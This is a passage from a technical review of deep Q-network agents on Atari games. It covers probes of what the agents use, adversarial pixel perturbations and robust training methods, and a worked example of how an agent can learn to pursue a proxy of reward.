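Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked in the other direction, choosing an output and searching for screens that produce it. When they adjusted the pixels directly to raise a Q-value, they got meaningless patterns. So they first trained a generator on 10,000 frames of the agent's own play to compress a screen into 100 numbers and redraw it. The training gave extra weight to areas with high saliency, so that the generator wouldn't leave out small objects, and penalised any difference between the agent's outputs for the original and the copy. They then looked for numbers $x$ that maximise

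$$Q(g(x),a) - \alpha R(x)$$

where $g(x)$ is the redrawn screen and $R(x)$ is a penalty for numbers unlike those of ordinary screens. In *Pong*, an agent playing from redrawn frames scored 14, the same as from real ones. In *Q\*bert* it scored 31 instead of 64, so the copies evidently lacked something it needed.

For *Seaquest*, Rupprecht and colleagues used a Double DQN agent trained for two million steps. They generated high-value screens for each action, and many of the screens for every action showed low oxygen. They argued that "up" is the only sensible action on such screens and concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched several games and confirmed this weakness, finding that the agent mostly died of suffocation, not collisions.

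However, the screens are poor evidence about how the network uses oxygen. A Q-value includes the state value, so a search for screens where "left" has a high value can find screens where every action does. If "left" has a value of 6 and "up" has a value of 8, the screen scores well in the search for "left", but the agent will go up. The generator had also learned from games that often ended in suffocation, so low-oxygen screens may have been common in its training data. Comparing the results with randomly generated screens would have tested this.

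Going up is also not always the right action, because the agent loses a life if it surfaces without a diver. If it is about to suffocate with no diver on board, it might as well keep shooting. The agent's discount factor was also only 0.95, which gives suffocation five seconds away a weight of 0.02, compared with 0.47 at a discount factor of 0.99. Even perfectly accurate Q-values would therefore have changed little until just before the agent suffocated.

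The method worked better in a driving simulator, with an agent trained by A2C. During training, pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. Screens generated to have low expected returns showed other cars and traffic lights, but never a car about to hit someone. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore suspected that the agent had not learned to avoid people. When they added pedestrians who crossed without looking, the agent ran them over.

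### Whether the oxygen findings conflict

Two other studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about oxygen. In one, Nikulin and colleagues show a PPO agent with an attention layer playing *Seaquest*. As oxygen runs low, the layer gives more weight to the area around the oxygen bar, and the submarine rises to refill. But this kind of agent averaged 1,368 points, compared with 1,920 for a standard PPO agent without the layer.

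Sygnowski and Michalewski trained Q-networks on the console's memory instead of the screen in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016). One of these networks scored 2,680 in its best test, while a DQN that learned from the screen reached 1,808. They write in their conclusion that the memory-based agents were "unaware" of the counters for oxygen and divers, but they describe no test of this. AtariARI reads the oxygen level from the same memory, so the network's input included it. Sygnowski and Michalewski also plotted the first layer's weights and found that memory cells 90 to 105 mattered a great deal, but they don't identify what those cells hold.

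These findings don't conflict, because they are about different agents. The two closest to contradicting each other are that Zahavy and colleagues' DQN had values that followed the oxygen level, while Rupprecht and colleagues' Double DQN gave high values to low-oxygen screens. The discount factor may explain the difference. Both the Double DQN and the memory-based networks used 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of 20 decisions, or 1.3 seconds of play, and these are the agents that, according to their papers, failed to take account of oxygen. Nobody has tested this explanation by retraining one of the agents with a higher discount factor.

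The best evidence that a Q-network used the oxygen level comes from Zahavy and colleagues' DQN, which surfaced when oxygen was critically low and it had a diver. Its input covers only about a quarter of a second, so it could have tracked the time since the last refill only from something on the screen, most obviously the oxygen bar. However, the score also rises over time, which makes it another possible cue, and none of these studies changed only the oxygen bar.

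### Tests of memorised play

An agent could also surface at the right moment by repeating a memorised routine. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) designed a Q-network to make such memorising easier to spot. They call it i-DQN, but it is unrelated to the i-DQN in the *Pong* comparison. The network turns a screen into 256 numbers and compares them with 20 learned reference points, or keys, for each action. Each key has a fixed value between −25 and 25, and an action's Q-value is the average of its keys' values, weighted by how well the screen matches each key. If a screen gives a weight of 0.8 to a key worth 25 and 0.2 to one worth −5, the Q-value is 19.

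A decoder then draws a picture of each key. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, the pictures showed yellow blobs in different places for different actions, so Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the network had memorised where Ms. Pac-Man was when each action led to reward. To check, they chose actions by comparing the screen directly with the decoded pictures. The chosen actions matched the network's at most 31% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. They note that 80 to 90% agreement would have suggested memorising, so this result supports the idea only weakly.

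Their other evidence comes from the edited games mentioned earlier, in which the agent passed an extra pellet in *Ms. Pac-Man* and kept shooting from the left at a reversed formation in *Space Invaders*. In the pellet test, the weights stayed concentrated on the usual keys, which suggests that the pellet had little effect on the network. Annasamy and Sycara conclude that the network reuses responses to particular arrangements of objects and doesn't represent how the objects interact.

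That may be right, but passing the pellet isn't necessarily a mistake. A detour of $n$ decisions delays all later rewards. If those rewards are worth 25, the most this network can predict, the delay lowers their discounted value by $25(1-0.99^n)$. For two decisions the loss is 0.5, less than the pellet's reward of 1. For six it is about 1.5, so a perfect agent with the same discount factor would also pass the pellet. The *Space Invaders* test is more convincing because the agent failed to clear the ships. But each test is a single handmade example, and neither shows how often an ordinary DQN would do the same.

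### Changing activations

Even a perfect probe of the oxygen level wouldn't show that the agent uses it. With 512 activations and 18 Q-values, there are at least 494 independent directions in which the activations can change without affecting any Q-value. Adding an amount $\delta$ along a direction $u$ changes the value of action $a$ by

$$\Delta Q(s,a) = \delta\, w_a\cdot u$$

The agent's choice can change only if this effect differs between actions.

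The usual tests set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations from another screen. Ablation is simpler, but it may put the network in a state that no real screen would produce. If it does, a drop in score shows only that the network has stopped working normally. Removing the buzzsaw feature from the CoinRun agent was more informative because it caused deaths by buzzsaw but not by other hazards.

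Researchers now often use a sparse autoencoder to choose what to edit, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They hope each feature will have a single meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of language models, notes that these features, like anything a probe finds, have to be tested by changing them and measuring the effect.

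*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to an agent for a game in which the player has to work out a hidden rule. The autoencoder takes as input the activations behind the agent's policy, not those behind a value estimate. Its training also rewards features that help predict the agent's action scores, so the features predict behaviour well, but the agent's network may not rely on them.

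*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) goes further and sets features to zero while a robot policy is running. In one model, three features accounted for nearly all of the drop in success rate. However, zeroing features chosen for one kind of event lowered the success rate almost as much when that event wasn't the target, so many of them probably support handling objects in general.

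Similar studies of value networks are hard to find, although the last layer of a DQN would be an easy place to start. An experimenter could train a linear probe for oxygen on *Seaquest* screens, remove the probe's direction from the activations, and check whether "up" still has the highest value when oxygen is low and a diver is on board. The experimenter could then repaint the oxygen bar on the same screens for comparison. If repainting the bar changed the agent's choice but removing the direction did not, the network would be using the oxygen level in some form that the probe did not detect.

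## Tiny pixel changes that reverse a Q-network's choice

Pixel changes too small for a person to see, called adversarial perturbations, can make a Q-network choose a different action. An attacker computes the perturbation from the network, keeps its size within a fixed limit, and adds it to what the agent observes without changing the game itself. These perturbations raise the possibility that Q-values depend partly on cues about value that people can't see.

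### How small changes add up

Suppose the network prefers action $a$ to action $b$ on screen $x$, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The gradient of the difference between the two Q-values gives the direction in which to move each pixel, and the attacker moves all of them by the full amount:

$$\eta = -\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x[\,Q(x,a)-Q(x,b)\,]\big)$$

A Jacobian saliency map uses the gradient of a single Q-value, whereas this perturbation uses the difference between two Q-values. The state value cancels in that difference, so the perturbation works only on the advantages.

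Suppose a linear network takes pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1, and the difference between its values for actions $a$ and $b$ depends on 1,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Suppose also that $a$'s value is higher by 0.04, the average gap Wang and colleagues found in *Seaquest*. Changing one pixel by 0.01 shifts the difference by only 0.0001. Changing all 1,000 by 0.01, each in the direction that favors $b$, shifts it by 0.1, so $b$'s value becomes higher by 0.06 and the agent takes $b$. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel, and the total shift would typically be about 0.003.

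The smallest limit that reverses the choice is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.04/10 = 0.004. That is about one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

A wider gap between the actions' Q-values makes the choice harder to reverse if the weights stay the same. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) reports that its variant of DQN widened the gap relative to the average Q-value in most games. That ratio can also rise when all the Q-values in a state fall by the same amount, which doesn't make the choice any harder to reverse.

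### The first attacks on DQN

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked agents playing *Chopper Command*, *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. They trained the agents with DQN, A3C and TRPO, which trains a policy directly. For DQN, they turned the Q-values into probabilities and used the gradient that lowers the chosen action's probability, so the attack favours all the other actions rather than a particular one.

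Even when it could change each pixel by at most 0.001, the attack often cut an agent's score by half or more. It worked on all three kinds of agent, but DQN was more vulnerable than the other two, especially in *Pong*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*. A change of 0.001 is only a quarter of a brightness step in an 8-bit image, so rounding to 8-bit values removes it. The attacker therefore has to change the network's input directly, since altering the game's display wouldn't have the same effect.

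Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change on a few pixels. Across DQN's 28,224 pixel values, a limit of 0.001 allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In *Pong*, this attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the DQN agent missed the real ball. For a given total change, this version generally lowered scores the most. It is also easier to interpret than the faint version, because a false ball misleads a network that uses the ball's position.

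Perturbations computed for one network also worked on other networks trained on the same game, but they were less effective. They were even less effective when the other network was trained with a different algorithm.

### Real information or an accident of the weights

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that tiny pixel changes can fool image classifiers because ordinary data contain non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the right answer but that a tiny change can reverse. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

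Such a pattern would give a Q-network real information about return. Suppose each enemy ship in *Space Invaders* covers 20 pixels with a brightness of 0.5, adding 10 units to the frame's total brightness. The total then indicates how many ships are left to shoot. But brightening each of the frame's 7,056 pixels by 0.0014 also adds about 10 units. A network that relied on total brightness would respond as if there were one more ship, although each pixel changed by less than half a brightness step.

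The rival explanation is that the network's output changes too sharply in response to input changes that its training data never constrained. If a pixel is black (a value of 0) on every training screen, its weight in a linear network keeps its random starting value, because each update to the weight is proportional to the pixel's brightness. If that weight is 0.3, brightening the pixel by 0.1 changes the output by 0.03, even though the pixel carried no information during training. Convolutional filters are harder to analyse because they apply the same weights all over the screen, but they can also respond strongly to patterns that no screen contains.

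Each explanation may be right for different perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws specific to one set of weights.

The best evidence for non-robust features comes from relabelling. An experimenter perturbs a picture of a dog until a classifier calls it a cat, labels it "cat", and trains a new network on many such pictures. The labels look wrong to a person, but the new network does well on ordinary pictures, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features.

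The same experiment is possible with Q-values, though none of the studies discussed here has done it. Researchers could perturb game screens until a trained Q-network's estimates changed, train a new network to predict the changed estimates from the perturbed screens, and test it on ordinary play. If the new network predicted returns accurately, that would support the non-robust features explanation.

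Transfer between networks is weaker evidence that the steepness is related to return. If the steepness came only from random starting weights, a perturbation made for one network should fail on another with different starting weights, yet Huang and colleagues' perturbations often worked. But networks with the same design and training screens may also become steep in similar directions for reasons unrelated to return.

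### One perturbation for many screens and games

Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether one perturbation works on many screens, using Double DQN agents trained on six Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation from one random screen, then added it to every screen of a different playthrough, from the same game or another. As a control, Korkmaz added random noise of the same overall size.

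The table shows the loss of score, averaged over ten episodes. A value of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had always taken the worst action.

| Game | New perturbation for each screen | One from the same game | One from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank Heist* | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| *Road Runner* | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| *James Bond* | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
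| *Crazy Climber* | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| *Time Pilot* | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| *Pong* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

These perturbations came from a search method that tends to change few pixels. With another standard method, perturbations from a different game had almost no effect in *Bank Heist*, *Crazy Climber* and *Time Pilot* (losses of 0.02 to 0.04). The sharing between games is therefore less general than it appears from the table.

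In *James Bond*, a single fixed perturbation did much more harm than a new one for each screen. It kept pushing the agent towards the same action, so the agent couldn't jump far enough to clear obstacles. In *Crazy Climber*, 71% of the changed choices switched to one action, and the agent got stuck.

Korkmaz argues that such consistent shifts point to a non-robust feature that the network uses to choose that action. But steepness would also produce them. In a linear network, adding the same pattern $v$ to any screen changes the value of action $a$ by the same amount, $w_a\cdot v$. The same action therefore gains the most on every screen, whether or not the pattern ever predicted return.

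The transfer between games is also ambiguous, because a faint pattern could predict return in both *Crazy Climber* and *Pong*, but the shared network design could explain the result equally well. Training Q-networks on the same screens with shuffled rewards would be a useful control, since nothing visible would then predict return. If the same perturbations still changed the ranking of actions much more than random noise did, information about return couldn't explain their effect.

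### Training a Q-network to resist

Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced SA-DQN in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). It adds a penalty to DQN's usual loss. For a training screen $s$ with best action $a^*$, the penalty is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\ne a^*}\,[\,Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\,],\ -c\Big\}$$

where $B(s)$ contains every version of the screen within the limit. Training looks for the version on which another action does best against $a^*$, and adjusts the weights to keep $a^*$ ahead. Once $a^*$ leads by the margin $c$ on all of them, the penalty has no further effect. SA-DDQN applies the same penalty to Double DQN.

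The 2020 paper also proves that an attack can do only limited damage if it barely changes the policy's action probabilities. A greedy agent's probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the guarantee is useful only where the attack leaves the chosen action unchanged.

RADIAL, a 2021 method by Oikarinen and colleagues, calculates how high and how low each Q-value could go within the limit on pixel changes. Suppose the best action's value could range from 4.95 to 5.05, and another's from 4.91 to 5.01. Because the ranges overlap, an attack might reverse the two actions' order, so RADIAL adjusts the network's weights to separate the ranges. It gives priority to pairs of actions whose values are far apart, since confusing those would lose the agent more reward.

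Li and colleagues took a different approach in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024). They minimise the largest error, including errors on slightly altered screens, instead of the average squared error that DQN minimises. An average can hide large errors in a few states. A network with an error of 1 in 1% of states and no error elsewhere has the same average squared error, 0.01, as a network with an error of 0.1 in every state, but the first gives an attacker much larger errors to exploit. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), illustrates why minimising the largest error should help. If the error is small everywhere, an attack can succeed only in states close to a boundary where the best action itself changes.

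### Whether robust training changes what the network uses

Robustly trained agents remained sensitive to some of the same patterns as ordinary agents, which suggests that the training did not remove all non-robust features. Korkmaz computed perturbations from ordinary Double DQN agents and added them to the screens of SA-DDQN agents. The losses were 0.40 in *Road Runner*, 0.76 in *Bank Heist* and 1.00 in *Pong*, compared with at most 0.06 for random noise. These results don't necessarily contradict SA-DDQN's guarantee, which applies when the change to each pixel is limited, because Korkmaz limited the overall size of the perturbation instead.

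*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. The study combined gradients from ten episodes to find the single direction to which an agent's choices were most sensitive. In SA-DDQN agents, this direction was concentrated on different parts of the screen than in ordinary agents. In *Road Runner* and *Freeway*, the SA-DDQN agents' sensitivity also varied much more from moment to moment.

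The results are compatible, because a network can be sensitive in many directions, and robust training may change which one is strongest without removing the others. But the 2024 measure is noisy in some games. When Korkmaz compared two sets of unaltered *Pong* episodes from the same agent, their similarity was only 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Like a gradient saliency map, the measure also can't show which game features the network relies on.

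### Rotation, blur and brightness

An attacker can ruin a Q-network's play without using its gradients. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz altered whole screens in simple ways that don't depend on the agent. In *Bank Heist*, an ordinary Double DQN agent averaged 2 points when the screen was rotated by 1.4 degrees and 13 when it was shifted by one pixel along each axis. In *Pong*, the agent lost every point when the screen was shifted by two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other.

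Korkmaz calls these changes imperceptible, based on a measure that compares the activations two images produce in a neural network. Some would be obvious to a person. The brightness setting for *River Raid* multiplies each pixel's value by 2.4 and subtracts 275, which turns every pixel darker than 115 on a scale from 0 to 255 black.

The blur in *Pong* replaces each pixel with the median of a 3-by-3 square. This erases any isolated object that fills fewer than five of the nine pixels, which on an 84-by-84 frame may well include the ball. If the ball is erased, losing the game is not evidence about hidden features, because the agent can't see the ball.

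Korkmaz concludes that ordinary agents cope better with such changes than robustly trained ones do. The main comparison hardly supports this. It reports losses of score on the same scale from 0 to about 1:

| Change | *Bank Heist*: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL | *Pong*: ordinary | SA-DDQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
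| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Performance collapsed for nearly every agent, with one clear exception: blur did not affect an SA-DDQN agent. Milder changes provide better evidence. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 levels ruined a robustly trained agent's performance but barely affected an ordinary agent's. Robust training had protected the agent against small, irregular changes, but not against a larger, uniform one.

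### Distorted Q-values

The penalty in SA-DQN only keeps the best action's Q-value above the others, whether or not the Q-values are accurate. Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, devised a test of how this affects the other actions' values. In a randomly chosen fraction of states, the experimenter makes the agent take its second-best action and measures how much the score falls. If the Q-values are accurate, making the agent take its lowest-valued action instead should reduce the score more.

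In *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2026) ran both versions on ordinary and robustly trained agents. The table shows the average drop in score as the fraction of altered choices rises from 0 to 1.

| Game | Ordinary: second-best | Ordinary: worst | Robust: second-best | Robust: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bank Heist* | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| *Road Runner* | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
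| *Freeway* | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

In all three games, the robust agents lost more by taking the action they ranked second than by taking the one they ranked last. This may not show that the ranking is wrong, because a Q-value is defined for a single departure from greedy play and the test forces many. But in one of the comparisons, the order was wrong at every fraction of forced actions, including the small fractions, where this objection is weakest.

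The robust agents also gave their best actions higher Q-values than ordinary agents did, even though the two groups scored about the same in normal play. So in these experiments, robust training made the Q-values less trustworthy. Korkmaz found similar distortions with SA-DDQN, RADIAL and the method of Li and colleagues.

An example based on Korkmaz's proof shows how the penalty can cause this. If three actions have true values of 1, 0.10 and 0.09, the network can raise the first and third by 10% and lower the second by 10%, giving 1.1, 0.09 and 0.099. This overestimates the best action and swaps the ranks of the other two. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the change adds about 0.007 to the ordinary loss but takes about 0.17 off the penalty, so training would favour the distorted values.

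However, the 2026 paper writes the penalty without the margin $c$. If $c$ were below about 0.76 in this example, the true values would already satisfy the penalty, and distorting them would not lower it further. A well-chosen margin might prevent some of the damage.

The paper also proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict in a linear network. In its example, the best action in one state is ahead by only $\epsilon/10$, so a tiny perturbation reverses the choice, but the agent then loses only $\epsilon/10$ in value. Li and colleagues' theory allows for such states near a boundary, and the conflict matters only if the agent is required never to change its action there.

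### Robust Q-learning in 2025 and 2026

Keeping the policy consistent under small perturbations remains one of the main defenses. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) traces this approach from SA-DQN through RADIAL. It also describes WocaR-RL, which learns a second value function for the worst case and mixes it with the ordinary one. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) covers another approach, which tries to guarantee how well a policy will perform under attack.

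*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) suggests that much of the protection may not come from the learned Q-values. It studies agents that track every state they might really be in and choose the action with the best worst case. Suppose "left" is worth 5 in one possible state and −10 in another, while "right" is worth 3 in the first and 2 in the second. The agent goes right because the worst outcome there is 2 rather than −10. If nobody is attacking and the first state is the real one, it gets 3 instead of 5.

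Earlier work had used this caution both in training and in choosing actions. Venkatesh and colleagues separated the effects of these two uses on a grid, a continuous version of the grid and CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Choosing actions cautiously provided most of the protection. Cautious training targets added a smaller gain on the original grid and no measurable gain on the continuous one. Without an attacker, the cautious rule sometimes made the agent too cautious on the original grid.

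This check is hard to apply exactly to a screen. The CartPole agent checks 16 possible states, two values for each of four numbers, whereas two values for each of DQN's pixels would give $2^{28{,}224}$ screens. In CartPole, two real states can also be so close that an attacker can pass one off as the other. Two different 8-bit Atari screens differ by at least 0.0039 at some pixel, so a change of at most 0.001 per pixel can never produce another possible screen. A Q-network could in principle ignore every perturbation that small and still have perfectly accurate values.

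A network that resists tiny pixel changes might still fail when the game itself changes. Wang and Liu (2025) found in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* that existing robust methods may not suit changes to the environment, and they proposed a separate training method for such changes. For example, a *Pong* agent that follows its opponent's paddle could resist every invisible perturbation and still miss the ball when the opponent stands still.

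## Whether greedy agents pursue reward or its proxies

A *Pong* agent that follows its opponent's paddle is using the paddle as a proxy for the ball's position, but the paddle is not its goal, because the agent isn't trying to get it anywhere. An agent that runs past a coin to reach the end of a level looks more like it has the wrong goal, because the end of the level is a proxy for the reward itself. Both agents rely on something that only accompanied what mattered in training.

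### The cases compared

How much a case reveals about what Q-learning agents pursue depends partly on whether the cue causes reward, provides information about the game that the rest of the screen doesn't, or only accompanies reward. It also depends on whether the cue raises all Q-values together or changes their order, whether someone intervened on the cue, and whether the agent in that case learned by Q-learning.

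| Cue | Relation to reward | Effect | Intervention | Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* tunnel | causes it | unknown | yes, but recorded only saliency | in the maps, not in the intervention |
| *Breakout* score | reveals which wall this is | none on play | yes | yes |
| *Enduro* countdown | reveals how many cars still pay | probably mostly shared | no | yes |
| *Seaquest* oxygen bar | reveals how long the submarine can stay down | probably on both value and order | no | yes |
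| *Amidar* score | only accompanies it | changed choices | yes | no (A2C) |
| *Sonic* scoreboard | only accompanies it | enough to choose actions by | yes, during training | probably not |
| *Pong* opponent's paddle | only accompanies it | changed choices | yes | yes |
| Procgen backgrounds | only accompany it | changed values, unclear for choices | yes | no (PPO) |
| Invisible pixel patterns | unknown | changed choices | yes | yes |
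| CoinRun end wall | only accompanies it | raised the critic's estimate | yes | no (PPO) |

Even an agent with perfectly accurate values would use the *Enduro* countdown, because it reveals hidden state. Relying on such a cue is therefore not a fault.

The *Pong* opponent is the only cue in the table that is a known proxy and also changed a Q-learning agent's choices when experimenters intervened. But the agent was mistaken about where the ball was, not about what earns reward. Any argument about whether a Q-learning agent can acquire the wrong goal therefore has to rely on how Q-learning works and on experiments with other kinds of agent.

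### The argument that Q-learning agents pursue reward

A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is an estimate of return. Training moves these estimates towards the true values. According to one argument, the agent therefore takes the actions that bring the most return, and so pursues reward. Liu's *4. Q-Learning and Value-Based RL* describes the method similarly, saying that Q-learning drops the separate actor and tries to learn the optimal Q-function directly.

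For a table of values, the mathematics supports the argument. Let $\mathcal{B}$ be the operation that replaces every entry in the table with its target, the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Apply it to two different tables, and the rewards cancel in the difference. Taking the maximum over actions can't widen a gap, and the discount factor shrinks it:

$$\max_{s,a}\left|\mathcal{B}Q_1(s,a)-\mathcal{B}Q_2(s,a)\right| \le \gamma \max_{s,a}\left|Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a)\right|$$

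If $Q_2$ is the optimal table $Q^*$, which $\mathcal{B}$ leaves unchanged, then each full pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 10 shrinks to at most 3.7 after 100 passes. The process can stop only at $Q^*$.

Q-learning updates one table entry at a time from sampled experience. The standard proof that it still converges requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state and the learning rate to shrink at a suitable pace. Under those conditions the argument is sound, at least for the discounted and perhaps clipped reward that the agent trains on, because the table would hold a correct value for every situation, including a level where the coin had moved.

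DQN meets neither condition. It encounters only a tiny fraction of the possible screens, and changing its network's value for one screen also changes the values for others. Even if training removed every error on the screens it visited, that would not determine the network's values for all the other screens.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, tested what a narrow range of experience does to DQN and PPO agents. In one of their grid worlds, a T-shaped maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour. The reward is 1 for the correct goal, -1 for the wrong one, and -0.1 for each step. A well-trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location reveals what the signal was. Its network can then predict every reward without using the signal. In the test maze, a patch of ice pushes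 the agent from one path onto the other, and an agent that relied on its location heads for the wrong goal.

PPO's return in the icy maze rose, then fell once the agent had settled on its two paths. DQN kept performing optimally in both mazes when its replay buffer held 100,000 steps, but got worse in the icy maze when the buffer held only 10,000. With the smaller buffer, it still performed well if it kept taking random actions a tenth of the time.

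This is the closest evidence here on Q-learning and proxies, and it is fairly encouraging, but it depends on the buffer containing the detours. The usual Atari buffer covers at most about 2% of a run of 200 million frames, so it may hold little besides the agent's recent habits. A bigger buffer can't help if the game itself creates the correlation, for example by placing every coin in training beside a wall. In Suau and colleagues' maze, by contrast, the agent's own behaviour created the correlation, and early exploration had broken it many times.

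A greedy agent maximises its estimate of return by construction, since it always chooses the action with the highest Q-value. But Q-values are called estimates of return because the network was trained to predict return. On a screen unlike any in training, its Q-values may not approximate return.

### A coin beside a wall

Suppose a Q-value is a weighted sum of two features. A coin contributes a feature of size 1 and a wall a feature of size 2, perhaps because the wall fills more of the screen:

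$$Q = w_c x_c + w_w x_w$$

In training, the coin always sits by the wall, and reaching them pays 10 and ends the episode. Every example therefore has $x_c = 1$, $x_w = 2$ and a target of 10. Gradient descent on half the squared error changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_c = \alpha\,(10-Q)\times 1, \qquad \Delta w_w = \alpha\,(10-Q)\times 2$$

so the wall's weight always grows twice as fast. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are 1 and 2 after one update, and $Q$ is 5. After another update they are 1.5 and 3, and $Q$ is 7.5. They settle at 2 and 4, where $Q = 2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2 = 10$ and the error is zero.

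If the coin and the wall are at opposite ends of a corridor, the agent's estimated return is 2 for the route to the coin and 8 for the route to the wall. The greedy agent chooses the higher estimate, so it goes to the wall and gets no reward, even though its estimates were exactly right on every training example.

Weights of 10 on the coin and 0 on the wall would have fitted the training data just as well, as would weights of 0 and 5, so the reward alone doesn't determine which weights the agent learns. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is 20 here, compared with 100 for the coin alone and 25 for the wall alone. If the coin had been the larger feature, the agent would have gone to the coin, and an observer would have concluded that it had learned the intended goal.

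The weights also depend on earlier training. If an agent first encounters coins without walls, and each coin gives a reward of 10, it learns a weight of 10 for coins and 0 for walls. When walls later appear beside the coins, its predictions are already correct, so the wall's weight stays at 0.

An agent that used a table instead of a network would have no learned value for a coin without a wall. If the table's entries started at zero, both ends of the corridor would be worth 0 and the agent would choose between them arbitrarily. The network pursues the wrong goal because it shares features across screens, which also lets it play well on screens it has never seen.

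### What further training corrects

With frozen weights, the agent goes to the wall every time, no matter how often it finds nothing there. Researchers usually freeze the weights when they test DQN, and in most experiments on altered games.

If training continues, each unrewarded visit lowers the wall's weight. How the coin's value changes depends on whether the agent also replays its old levels. The table assumes the same learning rate of 0.1, and its replay columns also assume enough replay between visits to fit the old levels again.

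| Visits to the wall alone | Coin, new experience only | Wall, new experience only | Coin, with replay | Wall, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 6 | agent now goes to the coin | | 5.1 | 4.9 |

Without replay, the agent turns to the coin after three visits to the wall, only because the wall's value has fallen. With replay it takes six visits, but the coin's value rises before the agent has reached a coin away from the wall. This happens because lowering the wall's weight also lowers the predicted value of the old levels below 10, and correcting that error raises the coin's weight. Both versions eventually value the coin at 10. The wall's value falls to 0 with replay but stays at 1.7 without it, because the greedy agent has stopped going there.

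Further training can also fail to correct the agent's preference for the wall. Suppose the wall alone now gives a reward of 3. Without replay, the wall's value falls from 8 to 3 and stays there, still above the coin's value of 2. A purely greedy agent never tries the coin, so it never learns that the coin gives a reward of 10. Occasional random actions would fix this, and so would replaying old levels, which would raise the coin's value to 7.

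### How a shared increase becomes a preference

Many of the cues in the comparison seem to affect mainly the state value, so they have little effect on which action the agent chooses on the screen where they appear. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up to the work on policy confounding, cites an argument that the advantage measures an action's causal effect on return. A cue that raises every action's value equally doesn't change any action's advantage.

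The training targets can nevertheless turn such a cue into a goal, because an action's target includes the value of the state it leads to. Suppose one door of a hall leads to a room with a wall in view, and another leads to a room with a coin. The network assigns a value of 8 to the first room and 2 to the second. The Q-values for the hall come to favor the door to the wall, so the agent learns to take it. Painting a wall onto the screen the agent sees in the hall would be a poor test for this preference, since that might again raise both doors' values equally.

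An agent that keeps learning will correct this kind of error. The values in the wall room fall when no reward follows, and the door's target falls with them. The agent will keep preferring the cue only if the cue still correlates with reward or training has ended.

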